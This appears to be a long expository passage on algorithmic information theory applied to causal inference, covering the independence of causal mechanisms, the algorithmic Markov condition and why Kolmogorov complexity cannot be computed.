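In the Gaussian example, the difference is a few dozen bits, small enough for the choice of universal machine to matter. Janzing and Schölkopf also constructed distributions for which the difference grows without limit.

In a numerical example, X is a string of 1,000 bits. Each bit is 1 with probability 0.2 or 0.6, and a random 1,000-bit string c specifies which probability applies at each position. Y is a noisy copy of X in which each bit flips with probability 0.1 or 0.3, as specified by a second random 1,000-bit string d. Describing P(X) amounts to describing c, and describing P(Y|X) amounts to describing d, so the two descriptions for X → Y total 2,000 bits plus a constant.

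In the other direction, the probability that Y has a 1 at a given position is 0.26, 0.38, 0.58 or 0.54, depending on the entries of both c and d. All four values differ, so P(Y) determines both strings and takes 2,000 bits to describe. The probabilities in P(X|Y) also differ across the four combinations, so P(X|Y) takes another 2,000 bits, which brings the total for Y → X to 4,000 bits. For strings of n bits, the total is 2n for X → Y and 4n for Y → X.

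If every bit of X flips with the same probability, d has no effect. P(X) takes n bits to describe and P(Y|X) takes almost none, but P(Y) and P(X|Y) both depend on c, so the totals are about n bits for the first pair and 2n for the second. The result is the same if the flip probabilities vary but all positions of X have the same probability of a 1. If neither varies, all the complexities are constant and the two directions don't differ.

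The asymmetry comes from counting. If there are N possibilities for P(X) and M for P(Y|X), there are N × M combinations, and each may give a different P(Y) and P(X|Y). Specifying P(X) and P(Y|X) takes log₂ N + log₂ M bits, while specifying P(Y) and P(X|Y) separately can take twice as many.

It can never take more than twice as many, apart from a constant. Both P(Y) and P(X|Y) can be computed from the joint distribution, so neither is more complex than P(X,Y). The joint distribution is in turn no more complex than P(X) and P(Y|X) together. Hence

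K(P(Y)) + K(P(X|Y)) ≤ 2 × (K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X))) up to a constant.

These large complexities can be detected in samples of moderate size. If we know that each position's probability of a 1 is either 0.2 or 0.6, and we draw the whole string X 150 times, counting the 1s at each position recovers all 1,000 entries of c with a probability above 99%. For a string of a million positions, 240 draws are enough, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the length.

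### Comparing parts of a sample

The complexity of a "true" distribution is awkward to use, since a coin's bias might be a number that no program can compute. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore derived another asymmetry, which concerns only the observed data. They applied the algorithmic Markov condition to a graph containing the source, the machine and the individual observations.

Suppose X causes Y, and divide the sample into two parts. Let x₁ and y₁ be the strings of x-values and y-values in the first part, and x₂ and y₂ those in the second. The source affects x₁ and x₂, and the machine affects y₁ and y₂. Each y-string also depends on the x-string from the same part. Grouping the observations this way keeps the number of nodes fixed and the strings long enough for their complexity to be meaningful.

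Two paths connect x₁ with y₂ in this graph. One runs back to the source and then through x₂, so conditioning on x₂ blocks it. The other runs through y₁ and the machine, and has a collider at y₁. It is blocked because we don't condition on y₁. By the Markov condition,

I(x₁:y₂|x₂*) = 0 up to a constant.

The same holds if we swap the two parts of the sample, but it need not hold if we swap x and y. If we know y₂ and then learn x₂, we gain information about both the source and the machine, which may help us describe y₁.

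The asymmetry can show up with only two observations. Suppose that a source emits the same string of 1,000 random bits every time, and a machine removes 200 bits from either the beginning or the end, choosing at random. Half the time, the two outputs will have lost different ends. Say that y₁ has lost the last 200 bits and y₂ the first 200, while x₁ and x₂ are both the full string. If we already have x₂, then x₁ adds nothing to the description of y₂, as X → Y requires. For the reverse direction we need the information that y₁ and x₂ share given y₂. The formula with four complexities gives

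I(y₁:x₂|y₂*) = 1,000 + 1,000 − 1,000 − 800 = 200.

These 200 bits are the beginning of the original string, which y₁ and x₂ contain and y₂ lacks. If Y were the cause, the machine would have to add to y₂ the same bits that appear in the source's other output, y₁. So we reject Y → X, unless the machine and the source share information. We can do this with only two observations, from which a statistician could conclude very little.

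For larger samples, Janzing and Schölkopf propose a related test that uses estimates of the distributions. Estimating P(X) and P(Y|X) from the same data can make the estimates dependent even if X is the cause, because the frequencies of the x-values influence both. They therefore estimate P(Y|X) from a subsample whose x-values contain little information about their frequencies in the full data. For example, if 900 of 1,000 patients took a low dose of a drug and 100 took a high dose, we might keep 50 from each group. We may use the x-values to choose the subsample, but not the y-values. If X is the cause, the two estimates cannot share more information than the subsample's x-values share with the estimate of P(X). If they do, we reject X → Y.

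The condition on parts of a sample also has a purely statistical counterpart. Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022), in *Causal de Finetti*, study exchangeable data, whose joint probability does not depend on the order of the observations. Exchangeable observations need not be independent, because they may all depend on the same unknown parameter. Their condition for X → Y is that, given the first n values of X, the first n values of Y are independent of the next value of X. Suppose a patient's symptom causes a doctor's diagnosis. If we know the patient's symptom, another patient's symptom does not help us predict the diagnosis. This independence does not hold in the reverse direction, because another patient's diagnosis is evidence of how common the symptom is, which can help us infer the first patient's symptom from her diagnosis.

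For infinite exchangeable sequences of binary pairs, Guo and colleagues proved that their condition implies two statistically independent parameters, one governing P(X) and the other P(Y|X). This turns the independence of mechanisms into an ordinary statistical statement and makes the causal direction identifiable. But a single i.i.d. sample reflects only one value of each parameter and can't show whether they vary independently, so the method needs data from several environments, such as different hospitals. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, argue from 108 real cause-effect pairs that exchangeability usually describes such data better than the i.i.d. assumption.

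### Which coincidences count

Faithfulness is the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Lemeire and Dirkx argued that it follows from the independence of mechanisms. Lemeire and Janzing (2013) went further in *Replacing Causal Faithfulness with Algorithmic Independence of Conditionals*, treating the independence of mechanisms as the better principle where the two disagree.

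The two principles agree on most cancelling effects. In one of Lemeire's examples, A affects D along two paths, one through B and one through C. The effects are linear, with strength α from A to B, β from A to C, γ from B to D and δ from C to D. The two paths cancel when αγ = −βδ, and A and D are then independent despite the arrows. Let α = 0.731, β = 0.412 and δ = −0.859. The paths cancel only if γ is about 0.484, which we can compute from the other three numbers. Describing each mechanism separately therefore wastes the bits used to encode γ, and both principles rule out the graph.

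But the paths also cancel if α, β and γ are all 1 and δ is −1. Faithfulness still rules out the graph, but the independence of mechanisms allows it, because such simple numbers take almost no bits to describe separately, so describing them jointly saves almost nothing. The disagreement comes from different assumptions about how nature sets the parameters. The usual defence of faithfulness assumes they are drawn from a probability density, which gives every exact value a probability of zero. Lemeire and Janzing instead use Solomonoff's prior, where a setting with complexity K has a probability roughly proportional to 2 to the power −K. Simple settings, including ones that make the paths cancel, then occur fairly often.

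Independence of mechanisms seems a more realistic assumption than faithfulness in at least two common cases. One is encryption by coin toss, where each encrypted bit is independent of the message bit, so the true graph violates faithfulness. The graph still satisfies independence of mechanisms, because a fair coin and a rule for flipping a bit are both simple. The other case is a deterministic relation. In a chain X → Y → Z where Y is a fixed function of X, knowing X leaves nothing uncertain about Y, so Y and Z are independent given X even though an arrow joins them. This graph also violates faithfulness, but the extra independence comes from a single mechanism, and information about one mechanism still doesn't help describe another.

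Lemeire then worked out what it takes to get faithfulness back. For discrete variables, it follows from the independence of mechanisms if four further conditions hold:

- The parameters are complex, even given the rest of their own mechanism.
- No arrow is superfluous.
- No variable is a function of the others.
- No two-valued cause multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor that is the same for every value of another cause. In that case, learning the outcome can leave two independent causes independent, although they meet at a collider.

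The first condition limits the principle in practice, because we know parameters only as precisely as the data allow, and a parameter known to two digits is never very complex. Lemeire therefore recommends applying the principle when there is enough data for the parameters to be sufficiently complex.

### An arrow of time

Cause and effect differ in time and in the complexity of their descriptions. Janzing and colleagues trace both differences to the principle that the initial state of a physical system shares no algorithmic information with the law by which the system evolves. An initial state here is one that has not yet interacted with that law.

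For a closed system with finitely many states and an invertible law D, the principle implies that complexity cannot decrease. Suppose that the later state D(s) had a shorter description than the initial state s. We could then describe s by describing D(s) and adding an instruction to undo D. Knowing D would therefore shorten the description of s, which contradicts their independence. In symbols, and up to constants,

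K(s) = K(s|D*) = K(D(s)|D*) ≤ K(D(s)).

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed in 1982 that the complexity of a microscopic state could serve as its thermodynamic entropy. Under this interpretation, the inequality is a version of the second law of thermodynamics.

Suppose a gas has 2,500 particles on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, with at most one particle per cell. If the particles fill a square in one corner, a program can describe their arrangement in fewer than 20 bits plus a constant, because it needs little more than the square's two side lengths. A typical scattered arrangement takes about 8,100 bits to describe. A law that moved such an arrangement into the corner would have to share more than 8,000 bits with it, so the principle rules out that combination of law and arrangement.

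Kolmogorov complexity can increase much more slowly than thermodynamic entropy. Physical laws are usually simple, so we can describe a gas that has spread out from a corner by describing its initial state in the corner, the law and the number of time steps t. Its complexity therefore rises by only about log₂ t bits, however disordered it looks. The principle still excludes the reverse process, because a scattered gas that will reassemble in the corner after exactly t steps contains information about t, which counts as part of the law D.

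The independence of P(cause) and P(effect|cause) follows from the same principle. Suppose many copies of a system each have their own environment, and the systems' initial states are independent of the environments and the law. If we call a system's initial state the cause and its final state the effect, the initial states alone determine P(cause). The environments and the law determine P(effect|cause), apart from sampling error. The two distributions are therefore computed from independent objects by simple programs, which cannot create shared information.

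Shannon entropy is a poor guide to causal direction. Janzing and colleagues describe a beam of particles that bounces off an uneven wall. Each particle crosses a line in front of the wall at position x on its way in and at position y on its way out. The incoming beam is independent of the wall's shape, but the wall bunches the outgoing particles in some places and thins them out in others. The distribution of y is therefore at least as complex as that of x, but its Shannon entropy is typically lower. Janzing warns in his slides against inferring that the variable with lower entropy is the cause. The complexity argument fits everyday experience better. Photographs show the past, for example, because light carries information about objects it has already struck.

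Someone who knew the shape of the wall could aim the particles so that they came out evenly spread. The incoming beam would then be more complex than the outgoing one, and the rule would give the wrong direction. Janzing and colleagues reply that the aiming belongs to the mechanism, and that the initial state is the state of the particles before anyone aimed them. This saves the principle, but to apply it we have to know that nobody prepared the beam with the wall in mind. A similar problem arises when a system and its environment have interacted before, which they compare to a hidden common cause of two variables. They also allow for background information that the state and the law share, such as the rules of motion known to someone who sets up a billiard table. They concede that judging independence relative to this background makes the principle somewhat tautological, but note that its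 mathematical consequences are not trivial.

The principle may be most useful where nobody can measure the entropy of the whole system. For example, we might have a recording of music and a recording of its echo elsewhere in the building, without knowing which is which. We can't track the entropy of all the air. But the echo combines the music with the building's acoustics, so if the music and the acoustics are independent, the echo is the more complex signal, except in special cases.

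## Defects that unlimited computing power would not cure

If a machine could return the exact Kolmogorov complexity of any string, we could calculate how much information two essays share, or check whether a causal graph accounts for the joint complexity of its strings. Some problems would remain, because they concern what we can infer about causes from these numbers.

### How many shared bits are enough

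The algorithmic Markov condition holds only up to a constant. This is a definite claim about a sequence of ever longer strings, since the shared information either stays below some fixed bound or doesn't. But any finite amount of shared information is below some constant, so the condition is not a definite claim about three particular objects. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore leave the threshold for dependence open.

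The amount of information two strings share, K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), depends on the choice of universal machine. If the translators between two machines take 200 bits in each direction, switching machines can change each term by up to 200 bits and the shared information by up to 600. Two short notes that share 300 bits on one machine might therefore share nothing on the other, although two essays that share 2,000 bits would be dependent on either machine.

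Janzing and Schölkopf reply that the cut-off in a statistical test is just as arbitrary. This is only partly right. A significance level of 5% has a meaning, namely how often the test will report a dependence between independent variables. A threshold in bits has a similar meaning if we know the distribution P from which x came. Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025), in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, measure how unusual x is by its randomness deficiency,

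δ(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x|P*),

which is the number of bits by which the shortest description of x, given P*, beats the code built for P. A draw from P has a deficiency of k bits or more with a probability of at most 2 to the power −k. The same reasoning covers shared information. If x records 1,000 fair coin tosses and y is any string unrelated to them, the chance that y lets us describe x in 980 bits or fewer is at most one in a million. This bound holds on every universal machine, as long as we choose the machine before seeing the data. But nobody knows the distribution from which a novel or a genome came, so for such objects a threshold in bits has no error rate.

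A different measure of information would not remove the choice. Doubrovinski proved that any measure of how far x determines y that meets a few natural requirements agrees with conditional complexity up to logarithmic terms. One requirement is that a description of k bits can single out only about 2ᵏ strings.

### Probabilities with endless digits

The rule for telling cause from effect compares the complexities of distributions, but even a single coin's distribution has infinite complexity if no program can compute the coin's bias. Marx and Vreeken restrict the independence of mechanisms to distributions of finite complexity, and Ebtekar and colleagues also assume that a program can compute P. Even with this restriction, as Janzing and Schölkopf point out, two coins can have very different complexities when no feasible number of tosses could distinguish them. A bias of 1/π counts as simple,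 while a bias that agrees with it for thirty digits and then continues with a million random ones counts as enormously complex.

One proposed remedy is to describe probabilities only to a chosen accuracy. A bias given to two decimal places then takes at most 7 bits, and a distribution over a large set has a short description if it lies close to a simple curve such as a Gaussian.

This also shrinks the difference between cause and effect. In the example where a two-valued X shifts a Gaussian Y, the totals at 20 bits per parameter were 60 bits for X → Y and 100 bits for Y → X. At 7 bits per parameter they are 21 and 35, and a change of machine could easily reverse a difference of 14 bits. More data improves precision slowly, because the error of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Each further bit takes four times as many observations, so 20 bits per parameter would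 take roughly a trillion.

*Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) notes that we can never determine a joint distribution completely, so it is hard to give the postulate empirical content. It points to Janzing and Schölkopf's alternative rules, which use only observed data. Their test on subsamples works even when the probabilities are uncomputable. In the earlier example with 1,000-bit strings, c selects the biases of X and d selects the flip probabilities that turn X into Y. If those probabilities are uncomputable, P(X) and P(Y|X) have infinite complexity and the information they share is undefined. We can still infer c and d from a sample if we know the possible values well enough to tell them apart. If c and d are the same random string, the two estimates share 1,000 bits. By Janzing and Schölkopf's calculation, the x-values of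 a well-chosen subsample of 250 observations share only about 8 bits with the estimate of P(X), so we reject X → Y.

This reply works best for variables with many parts, because the distribution of a single measured quantity is often close to a simple curve, which leaves few bits to share.

### Mechanisms that share a parameter

Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, argue that the independence of mechanisms does not follow from the algorithmic Markov condition, although the two formulas look alike. The Markov condition is about strings, but a distribution is a function that many different strings can describe, so it is unclear which strings the condition should apply to.

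If there are finitely many outcomes and we state their probabilities to finite precision, we can solve the problem of representation by listing the probabilities in a fixed order and using that table as the string. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) does this with fractions in lowest terms.

The Markov condition needs a causal graph, and we have to decide how the mechanisms fit into it. Ebtekar and colleagues draw each mechanism as a node without parents, with an arrow to the observation it helps to produce. The Markov condition then implies that the mechanisms share no information. It also implies that, once we know an observation's parents and its own mechanism, the other mechanisms don't help to compress it. The mechanisms' independence follows from drawing them without parents, so it remains a separate assumption, as Wendong and colleagues maintain. Janzing and Schölkopf likewise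 adopted it as a first principle.

A more damaging objection is that the rule can reject the true direction. In Wendong and colleagues' example, X is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ², and Y equals X plus independent Gaussian noise that also has variance σ². If σ² takes 20 bits to describe, then, apart from constants, P(X) and P(Y|X) each take 20 bits, but the joint distribution also takes only 20, because σ² has to be described only once. The sum of 40 bits exceeds the joint complexity, so the rule rejects X → Y.

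In the reverse direction, Y has variance 2σ², and X given Y = y has mean y/2 and variance σ²/2. Describing P(Y) and P(X|Y) separately therefore also takes 40 bits, so the rule rejects both directions.

Defenders can answer that the match needs an explanation, since two unrelated 20-bit numbers agree only about once in a million cases. Perhaps X is the error of a measuring device and Y adds a second error from the same device. A further causal link then connects the source of X with the machine that produces Y, and X → Y can still hold in the larger graph. The rule would have detected a real connection, but it would no longer give the direction, because the two sums are equal. If we instead treat σ² as background knowledge, all the complexities are constant and the rule rejects neither direction.

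The equal variances count against X → Y under the independence of mechanisms, but they are evidence for it if there is reason to expect equal variances. Emadi cites a result that linear Gaussian models are identifiable if all their noise terms have the same variance. The two variances are σ² and σ² for X → Y, but 2σ² and σ²/2 for Y → X, so only X → Y satisfies this assumption.

### Processes that repeat one mechanism

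Time series seem like a good test for a theory of causal direction, because we usually know the order in which the values occurred. Janzing and Schölkopf consider series in which each value depends only on the one before, and ask whether we could tell such a series from the same series reversed.

In a stationary series, the probabilities are the same at every time. The mechanisms P(X₂|X₁), P(X₃|X₂) and so on are therefore identical, so they share all their information. Janzing and Schölkopf write that independence of the mechanisms "fails spectacularly" here, which removes their justification for preferring the causal direction with simpler mechanisms.

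The preference would not help anyway, because if the forward rule has only one stationary distribution, the backward rule is more complex by at most a constant. A program can compute that distribution from the forward rule, then derive the backward rule from both. For example, a pointer with three positions might move one place clockwise each minute with probability 0.7 and otherwise stay put. Played backwards, it moves anticlockwise with the same probability, which is just as easy to describe.

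A series that has not settled down can still reveal its direction. In Janzing and Schölkopf's example, a particle starts at position z and moves one place right with probability q, or one place left otherwise. If z takes 30 bits to describe and q takes 10, the starting point and the forward rule together take 40 bits.

In the backward direction, the distribution of the final position depends on both z and q, so describing it takes 40 bits. The backward rule depends only on z, so it takes 30 bits. For example, if the particle is four places to the right of z after ten steps, it must have made seven moves to the right and three to the left. All orders are equally likely, so the last move was to the right with probability 0.7, whatever q is. The total is 40 + 30 = 70 bits, which puts the backward direction at a disadvantage because it counts z's 30 bits twice.

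Comparing the initial state with the law avoids comparing the repeated mechanism with itself. It follows the principle Janzing and colleagues proposed for physical systems, that the initial state is independent of the law. In a stationary series, however, the law determines the distribution at every time, so there is no independent initial state to compare with it. With this reply, the theory works for recordings that include the start of a process, but not for those that begin after the process has settled.

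### What observations leave open

Even an exact joint distribution may not tell us what would happen if we intervened. Emadi used Kolmogorov complexity to measure how much is missing. He considers models of n variables with values 0 and 1, each computed from its parents and its own independent noise, and distinguishes three levels of answers:

- Observational: the joint distribution of all the variables.
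- Interventional: the observational distribution, together with the distributions that result from setting any one variable to 0 or to 1.
- Counterfactual: for each variable, the joint distribution of the actual outcome and the outcomes that the same noise would have produced if the variable had been 0 or 1.

The causal description gap is the length of the shortest program that produces the higher-level answers when given the lower-level ones and n.

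One of his families of graphs resembles an electrical installation. A main switch is on or off with equal probability, and 30 relays copy it. Each of 30 lamps is on if the switch and all the relays wired to that lamp are on. There are 900 possible wires and so 2⁹⁰⁰ possible installations, which all look the same to an observer because everything is either on or off together, with equal probability. A program of constant length can describe this distribution.

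If we hold one relay off, the lamps wired to it stay dark, while the others still follow the switch. The interventional answers therefore reveal every wire, and for a randomly chosen installation they take about 900 further bits to describe. With m relays and m lamps, the gap is about m² bits. Emadi proved that this gap persists even if the probability of every event under intervention only needs to be accurate to within any fixed error below a quarter. Finding the wiring takes m different interventions in the worst case, and m are always enough.

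Every installation has the same joint distribution, so a rule that chooses the graph with the shortest description chooses the same graph each time and is right for at most one of the 2⁹⁰⁰. Doubrovinski found a similar limit in an abstract model of reproduction, where no criterion computed from the observed run alone can determine whether an offspring's machinery was built from a description or copied directly. Altering the parent's machinery reveals which occurred, because an offspring built from the description does not inherit the alteration.

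Defenders can object that the installation is an extreme case, since only two of its 2⁶¹ possible states ever occur. Emadi showed that if every state has a positive probability and the noise terms are independent, knowing the graph reduces the gap to a constant. If we don't know the graph but assume faithfulness, the gap is at most log₂(n!) bits (about 22 for ten variables) plus a small term. Gaps of this order occur when an arrow joins every pair of variables, because the data then fit any causal ordering. For two variables, the missing information is the direction of one arrow, which the independence of mechanisms is meant to supply. Hidden common causes are harder to deal with. In another of Emadi's families, they leave a gap of n/2 bits even if we know the graph and which variables share a hidden cause.

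Even complete experimental data can leave counterfactuals undetermined. Suppose half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may reverse every patient's outcome, curing those who would have stayed ill and preventing the others from recovering. Any randomized trial gives the same results in both cases. Emadi proved that for m independent pairs of this kind, the distributions from all possible interventions can leave m bits undetermined. Both mechanisms are also very simple, so description length gives little reason to prefer one.

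## Why the measure cannot be computed

No program can return the exact Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Kolmogorov stated this in 1965 without proof. Alexander Zvonkin and Leonid Levin published perhaps the first written proof in 1970, according to Vitányi's *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020).

### The shortest string of complexity above m

Suppose a program could compute K(x) for every string x. We could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order of length, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a chosen number m. Such a string exists for every m, because only finitely many programs have m bits or fewer.

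Suppose a program could compute K, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A search program could then use it to test strings in order until it found one with K greater than m, and print that string. Say the search instructions, including the program for K, take 10,000 bits, and m is one million. Writing down m takes fewer than 50 bits, so the whole search program takes fewer than 10,050. Yet it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can produce. This contradiction shows that no program computes K. If the program for K were much longer, we could choose a larger m, since the number of bits needed to write m grows only with its logarithm.

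*Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) relates this proof to Berry's paradox. The phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in fewer than twelve words" seems to define such an integer in eleven words. The usual resolution is that "definable" has no exact meaning. The length of the shortest program does have an exact meaning, so the contradiction shows instead that no program can compute it.

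Vitányi's version of the proof also rules out a program that gives the correct complexity of infinitely many strings and runs forever on the rest. We could run such a program on all strings in parallel until it reports a complexity above m, print that string, and reach the same contradiction. A program that never gives a wrong answer can therefore give the complexity of only finitely many strings.

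### The link to the halting problem

We can't reliably find K(x) by running all programs up to a certain length and keeping the shortest one that prints x, because some of them never halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. The list of candidates is finite, since a program that simply contains x and prints it is only slightly longer than x. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) points out that if an oracle could tell us which candidates halt, we could run only those and find K(x).

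Conversely, a program for K would solve the halting problem. Suppose we want to know whether a program p of n bits halts. We compute the complexity of every string of 2n bits, then run all programs side by side until each of these strings has appeared as the output of a program whose length equals the string's complexity. If p has not halted by the time this search ends, it never will.

To see why, suppose that p halts after more than t steps. We could then run p, count its steps, run every program shorter than 2n bits for the same number of steps, and print the first 2n-bit string that none of them has produced. Every 2n-bit string that has a shorter program is produced by one within t steps, so the printed string has a complexity of at least 2n. But p and some fixed instructions also describe this string, in n bits plus a constant. For large n this is less than 2n, a contradiction. (If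 p is too short for the argument, we can pad it with idle instructions.) So computing K and solving the halting problem are equally hard.

### Approaching the value from above

We can still approximate K(x) from above. *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (Li and Vitányi, 2008) describes how to run many programs in parallel so that none has to wait for another to halt. In stage k, we execute step i of program k − i, for each i. The estimate starts slightly above the length of x. Whenever a program shorter than the current estimate halts with output x, its length becomes the new estimate. Since the shortest program that prints x does halt, the estimate reaches K(x) in finite time.

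In general, we can't tell when the estimate has reached its final value. Suppose the estimate for a 1,000-bit string has stood at 1,000 bits for a trillion steps. Some shorter programs will still be running, and a 200-bit one may be about to print the string. If a program could recognise the final estimate, we could compute K by waiting for it. For the same reason, no computable function of the string's length can give a number of steps after which the estimate is always final. Vitányi adds that, for any fixed number of steps and any margin of error, the estimate is still too high by more than that margin for infinitely many strings.

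Vitányi also discusses what can still be computed. For very small Turing machines, researchers can work out which programs halt and so find the shortest ones. For longer strings, a program can produce a short list of candidates, at least one of which is within a constant of the shortest description's length. The list grows with the square of the string's length, so a 1,000-bit string has on the order of a million candidates, compared with about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in a naive search. We can't determine in general which candidate is the right one.

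Another option is to restrict the source of the strings to a suitable class of models. A computable function can then approximate K, and the probability that its error exceeds k bits falls exponentially with k. Vitányi notes that the researchers who proved this did not use it to produce concrete model classes.

### No proofs of high complexity

A 500-bit program that prints x proves that K(x) is at most 500. Showing that K(x) is above 500 requires ruling out every program of 500 bits or fewer, including those that are still running. A mathematical proof can sometimes do this, but Gregory Chaitin showed that such proofs have a limit.

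A formal theory is a set of axioms and a mechanical procedure for checking proofs. Suppose that such a theory proves only true statements about complexity, and that a program searches all possible proofs until it finds one of a statement of the form "K(x) exceeds 1,000,000", then prints x. If the axioms, proof checker and search instructions take 10,000 bits, the program has fewer than 10,050 bits, because it only needs to add the number 1,000,000. A program that short can't print a string whose complexity exceeds a million, so the theory contains no such proof, even though almost all strings a little longer than a million bits are that complex.

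Chaitin's theorem limits how large m can be when a theory proves a statement of the form "K(x) exceeds m". People sometimes summarise it as saying that a theory proves only finitely many such statements, but a theory may be able to settle what every program of up to five bits does, and then it can prove K(x) > 5 for infinitely many strings.

Adding axioms raises the limit, but the new axioms take many bits to describe. For example, we could add the axiom that one particular string has a complexity above two million bits. If this is true, the axiom takes about two million bits to describe, because it contains the string.

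The same reasoning applies to any procedure that produces lower bounds on Kolmogorov complexity, K, whether or not it uses proofs. *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated* (2020) states that any lower bound on K that a procedure can approximate from below stays under some constant for all strings.

### Shared information has errors in both directions

Causal inference depends on the shared information I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), where the joint complexity has a minus sign. Suppose we replace the three complexities with upper bounds, such as the sizes of compressed files. If these bounds are too high by e(x), e(y) and e(x,y) bits, our estimate of the shared information is wrong by

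e(x) + e(y) − e(x,y),

which can be positive or negative.

An ordinary compressor greatly overestimates the information shared by two copies of the first 1,000 binary digits of π. It finds no pattern in the digits but detects that the second copy repeats the first, so it counts 1,000 shared bits, even though a very short program can generate the digits.

As an example of a false negative, let x be 1,000 random bits and let y be x encrypted under a 128-bit key, using a well-known cipher with a short program. The pair has a complexity of at most 1,128 bits plus a constant, because x, the key and the cipher's program are enough to produce both strings. A compressor without the key detects no shared information, because the two strings look random and unrelated.

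| Pair of strings | K(x) | K(y) | K(x,y) | I(x:y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of π's digits, by compressor | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two copies of π's digits, true values | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Message and its encryption, by compressor | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Message and its encryption, true values | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,128 | 872 |

The table leaves out constants and the compressor's overhead.

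Upper bounds on complexity can still show that two strings share little information. Two strings can't share more information than either of them contains, so I(x:y) is at most K(x) and at most K(y), up to a constant. Once we find a short program for π, we know that the two copies of its digits share almost no information. The bound doesn't help with two complex strings, which may share anything from no information to nearly all of it.

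In the encryption example, someone with both strings could in principle find the key by trying all 2¹²⁸ possibilities. A key that turned the message into exactly the right 1,000 bits would almost certainly be the correct one. The search would take far too long on any real computer, but we know in advance the most steps it could take. No such limit exists for finding shared information in general.

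### Neither side of shared information can be approximated

Could some cleverer procedure approximate I(x:y) from one side, even though upper bounds on the three complexities don't? Bauwens and Terwijn, in *Notes on sum-tests and independence tests*, studied this problem by treating shared information as a kind of statistical test. Their tests assign a number of bits d(x,y) to every pair of strings, subject to the condition

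Σ 2^(−K(x)) × 2^(−K(y)) × 2^(d(x,y)) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all pairs. If we give each string x the weight 2^(−K(x)), and give a pair the product of its two weights as if the strings were independent, then the pairs with d(x,y) above k have a total weight of at most 2^(−k). A large value is therefore evidence against independence. The shared information I(x:y) satisfies the condition, because substituting it for d(x,y) turns each term into 2^(−K(x,y)), and these add up to at most 1.

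Approximating shared information from below fails completely, because no procedure can certify more than a fixed number of shared bits, whichever strings we give it. Suppose a procedure reported only true lower bounds on shared information, and these bounds could be arbitrarily large. We could run it on all pairs of strings until it reported that some pair shared at least a million bits, and then print that pair. If the search program is 10,050 bits long, neither string can contain more than 10,050 bits of information plus a constant, so they can't share a million. Bauwens (2013), in *Upper-semicomputable sumtests for lower semicomputable semimeasures*, gives a short proof along these lines that any independence test we can approximate from below stays under a constant.

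From above the situation is more complicated, because useful tests do exist. Choose a computable time limit T(n) for pairs of strings of length n, and let K_T(x,y) be the length of the shortest program that prints the pair within that limit. The test

d_T(x,y) = K(x) + K(y) − K_T(x,y)

never exceeds the shared information, apart from a constant. We can approximate it from above, because K_T(x,y) is computable and our estimates of K(x) and K(y) only fall. A more generous time limit brings the test closer to I(x:y). Bauwens and Terwijn proved that for two nearly incompressible strings of equal length, these tests are as good as any that we can approximate from above, up to an error logarithmic in the length.

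But none of these tests is the best. Given a time limit, let a be the first n-bit string that no program shorter than n bits prints within the limit. With more time, a short program can find a by running all those programs up to the limit and picking the first n-bit string that none of them prints. Take n random bits as x, and make y by flipping the bits of x wherever a has a 1. The strings x and y share almost all of their n bits of information, because a short program can compute a and use it to turn either string into the other. Within roughly the original time limit, though, they look unrelated. If a short, fast program could compute y from x, we could get a by comparing the two strings, but a has no short, fast program.

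A test with a longer time limit finds nearly n shared bits in this pair, but fails on another pair. I(x:y) is at least as large as the value of every such test, up to the logarithmic error. If we could approximate I(x:y) from above, it would be the best of these tests, but no best test exists, so we cannot. Bauwens and Terwijn had asked whether the steady improvement of statistical tests for independence could end in an ideal test. Shared information is the limit of the sequence of tests, but it cannot itself be approximated in this way.

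The normalised information distance is also uncomputable. It divides the larger of K(x|y) and K(y|x) by the larger of K(x) and K(y), and like the distance used for the chain letters, it runs from about 0 to about 1. *Normalized Information Distance is Not Semicomputable* (2010) uses a similar pair of strings, one made by flipping bits of the other, to show that we can't approximate this distance from below. We can't approximate it from above either. The 2020 work on the same distance adds that no approximation from below can stay within a fixed error smaller than one half, which is about the largest error we would get by always guessing one half.

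### Comparing the two directions

Fortnow's proof in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Causation* concerns the simpler task of deciding which of K(x|y) and K(y|x) is larger, without needing the value of either. Suppose a program could decide this for any two strings. We could then use it to search for a string x of 3,000,000 bits such that K(x|y) exceeds K(y|x) for every string y of 1,000,000 bits.

Some strings of about 3,000,000 bits are incompressible. If x is one of them and y is a string of about 1,000,000 bits, knowing y saves at most about 1,000,000 bits in describing x, so K(x|y) is at least about 2,000,000. K(y|x) is at most about 1,000,000, since a program can contain y.

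The string x that the search finds must also have a complexity of at least 750,000. Suppose K(x) were lower. Then K(x|y) would be below about 750,000 for every y. But there are not enough programs shorter than 1,000,000 bits to produce every possible y from x, so at least one y has K(y|x) of 1,000,000 or more. For that y, K(y|x) would be larger than K(x|y), which contradicts how we chose x. The search program needs only some fixed instructions and the number 3,000,000. If the instructions take 10,000 bits, the program is far shorter than the complexity of the string it prints, which is the same contradiction as before.

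A commenter on Fortnow's post described a case in which uncomputability creates a difference between directions. Two devices send each other one bit at regular intervals, and we want to know from the list of paired bits which device is replying to the other. For each possible order, we find the length of the shortest program that produces each device's bits from the bits it has received so far, and add the two lengths. The totals for the two orders can differ by almost a factor of two. The asymmetry in ordinary complexity is slight, but it accumulates over many rounds. We can't compute these totals either, so the difference doesn't give us a usable test.

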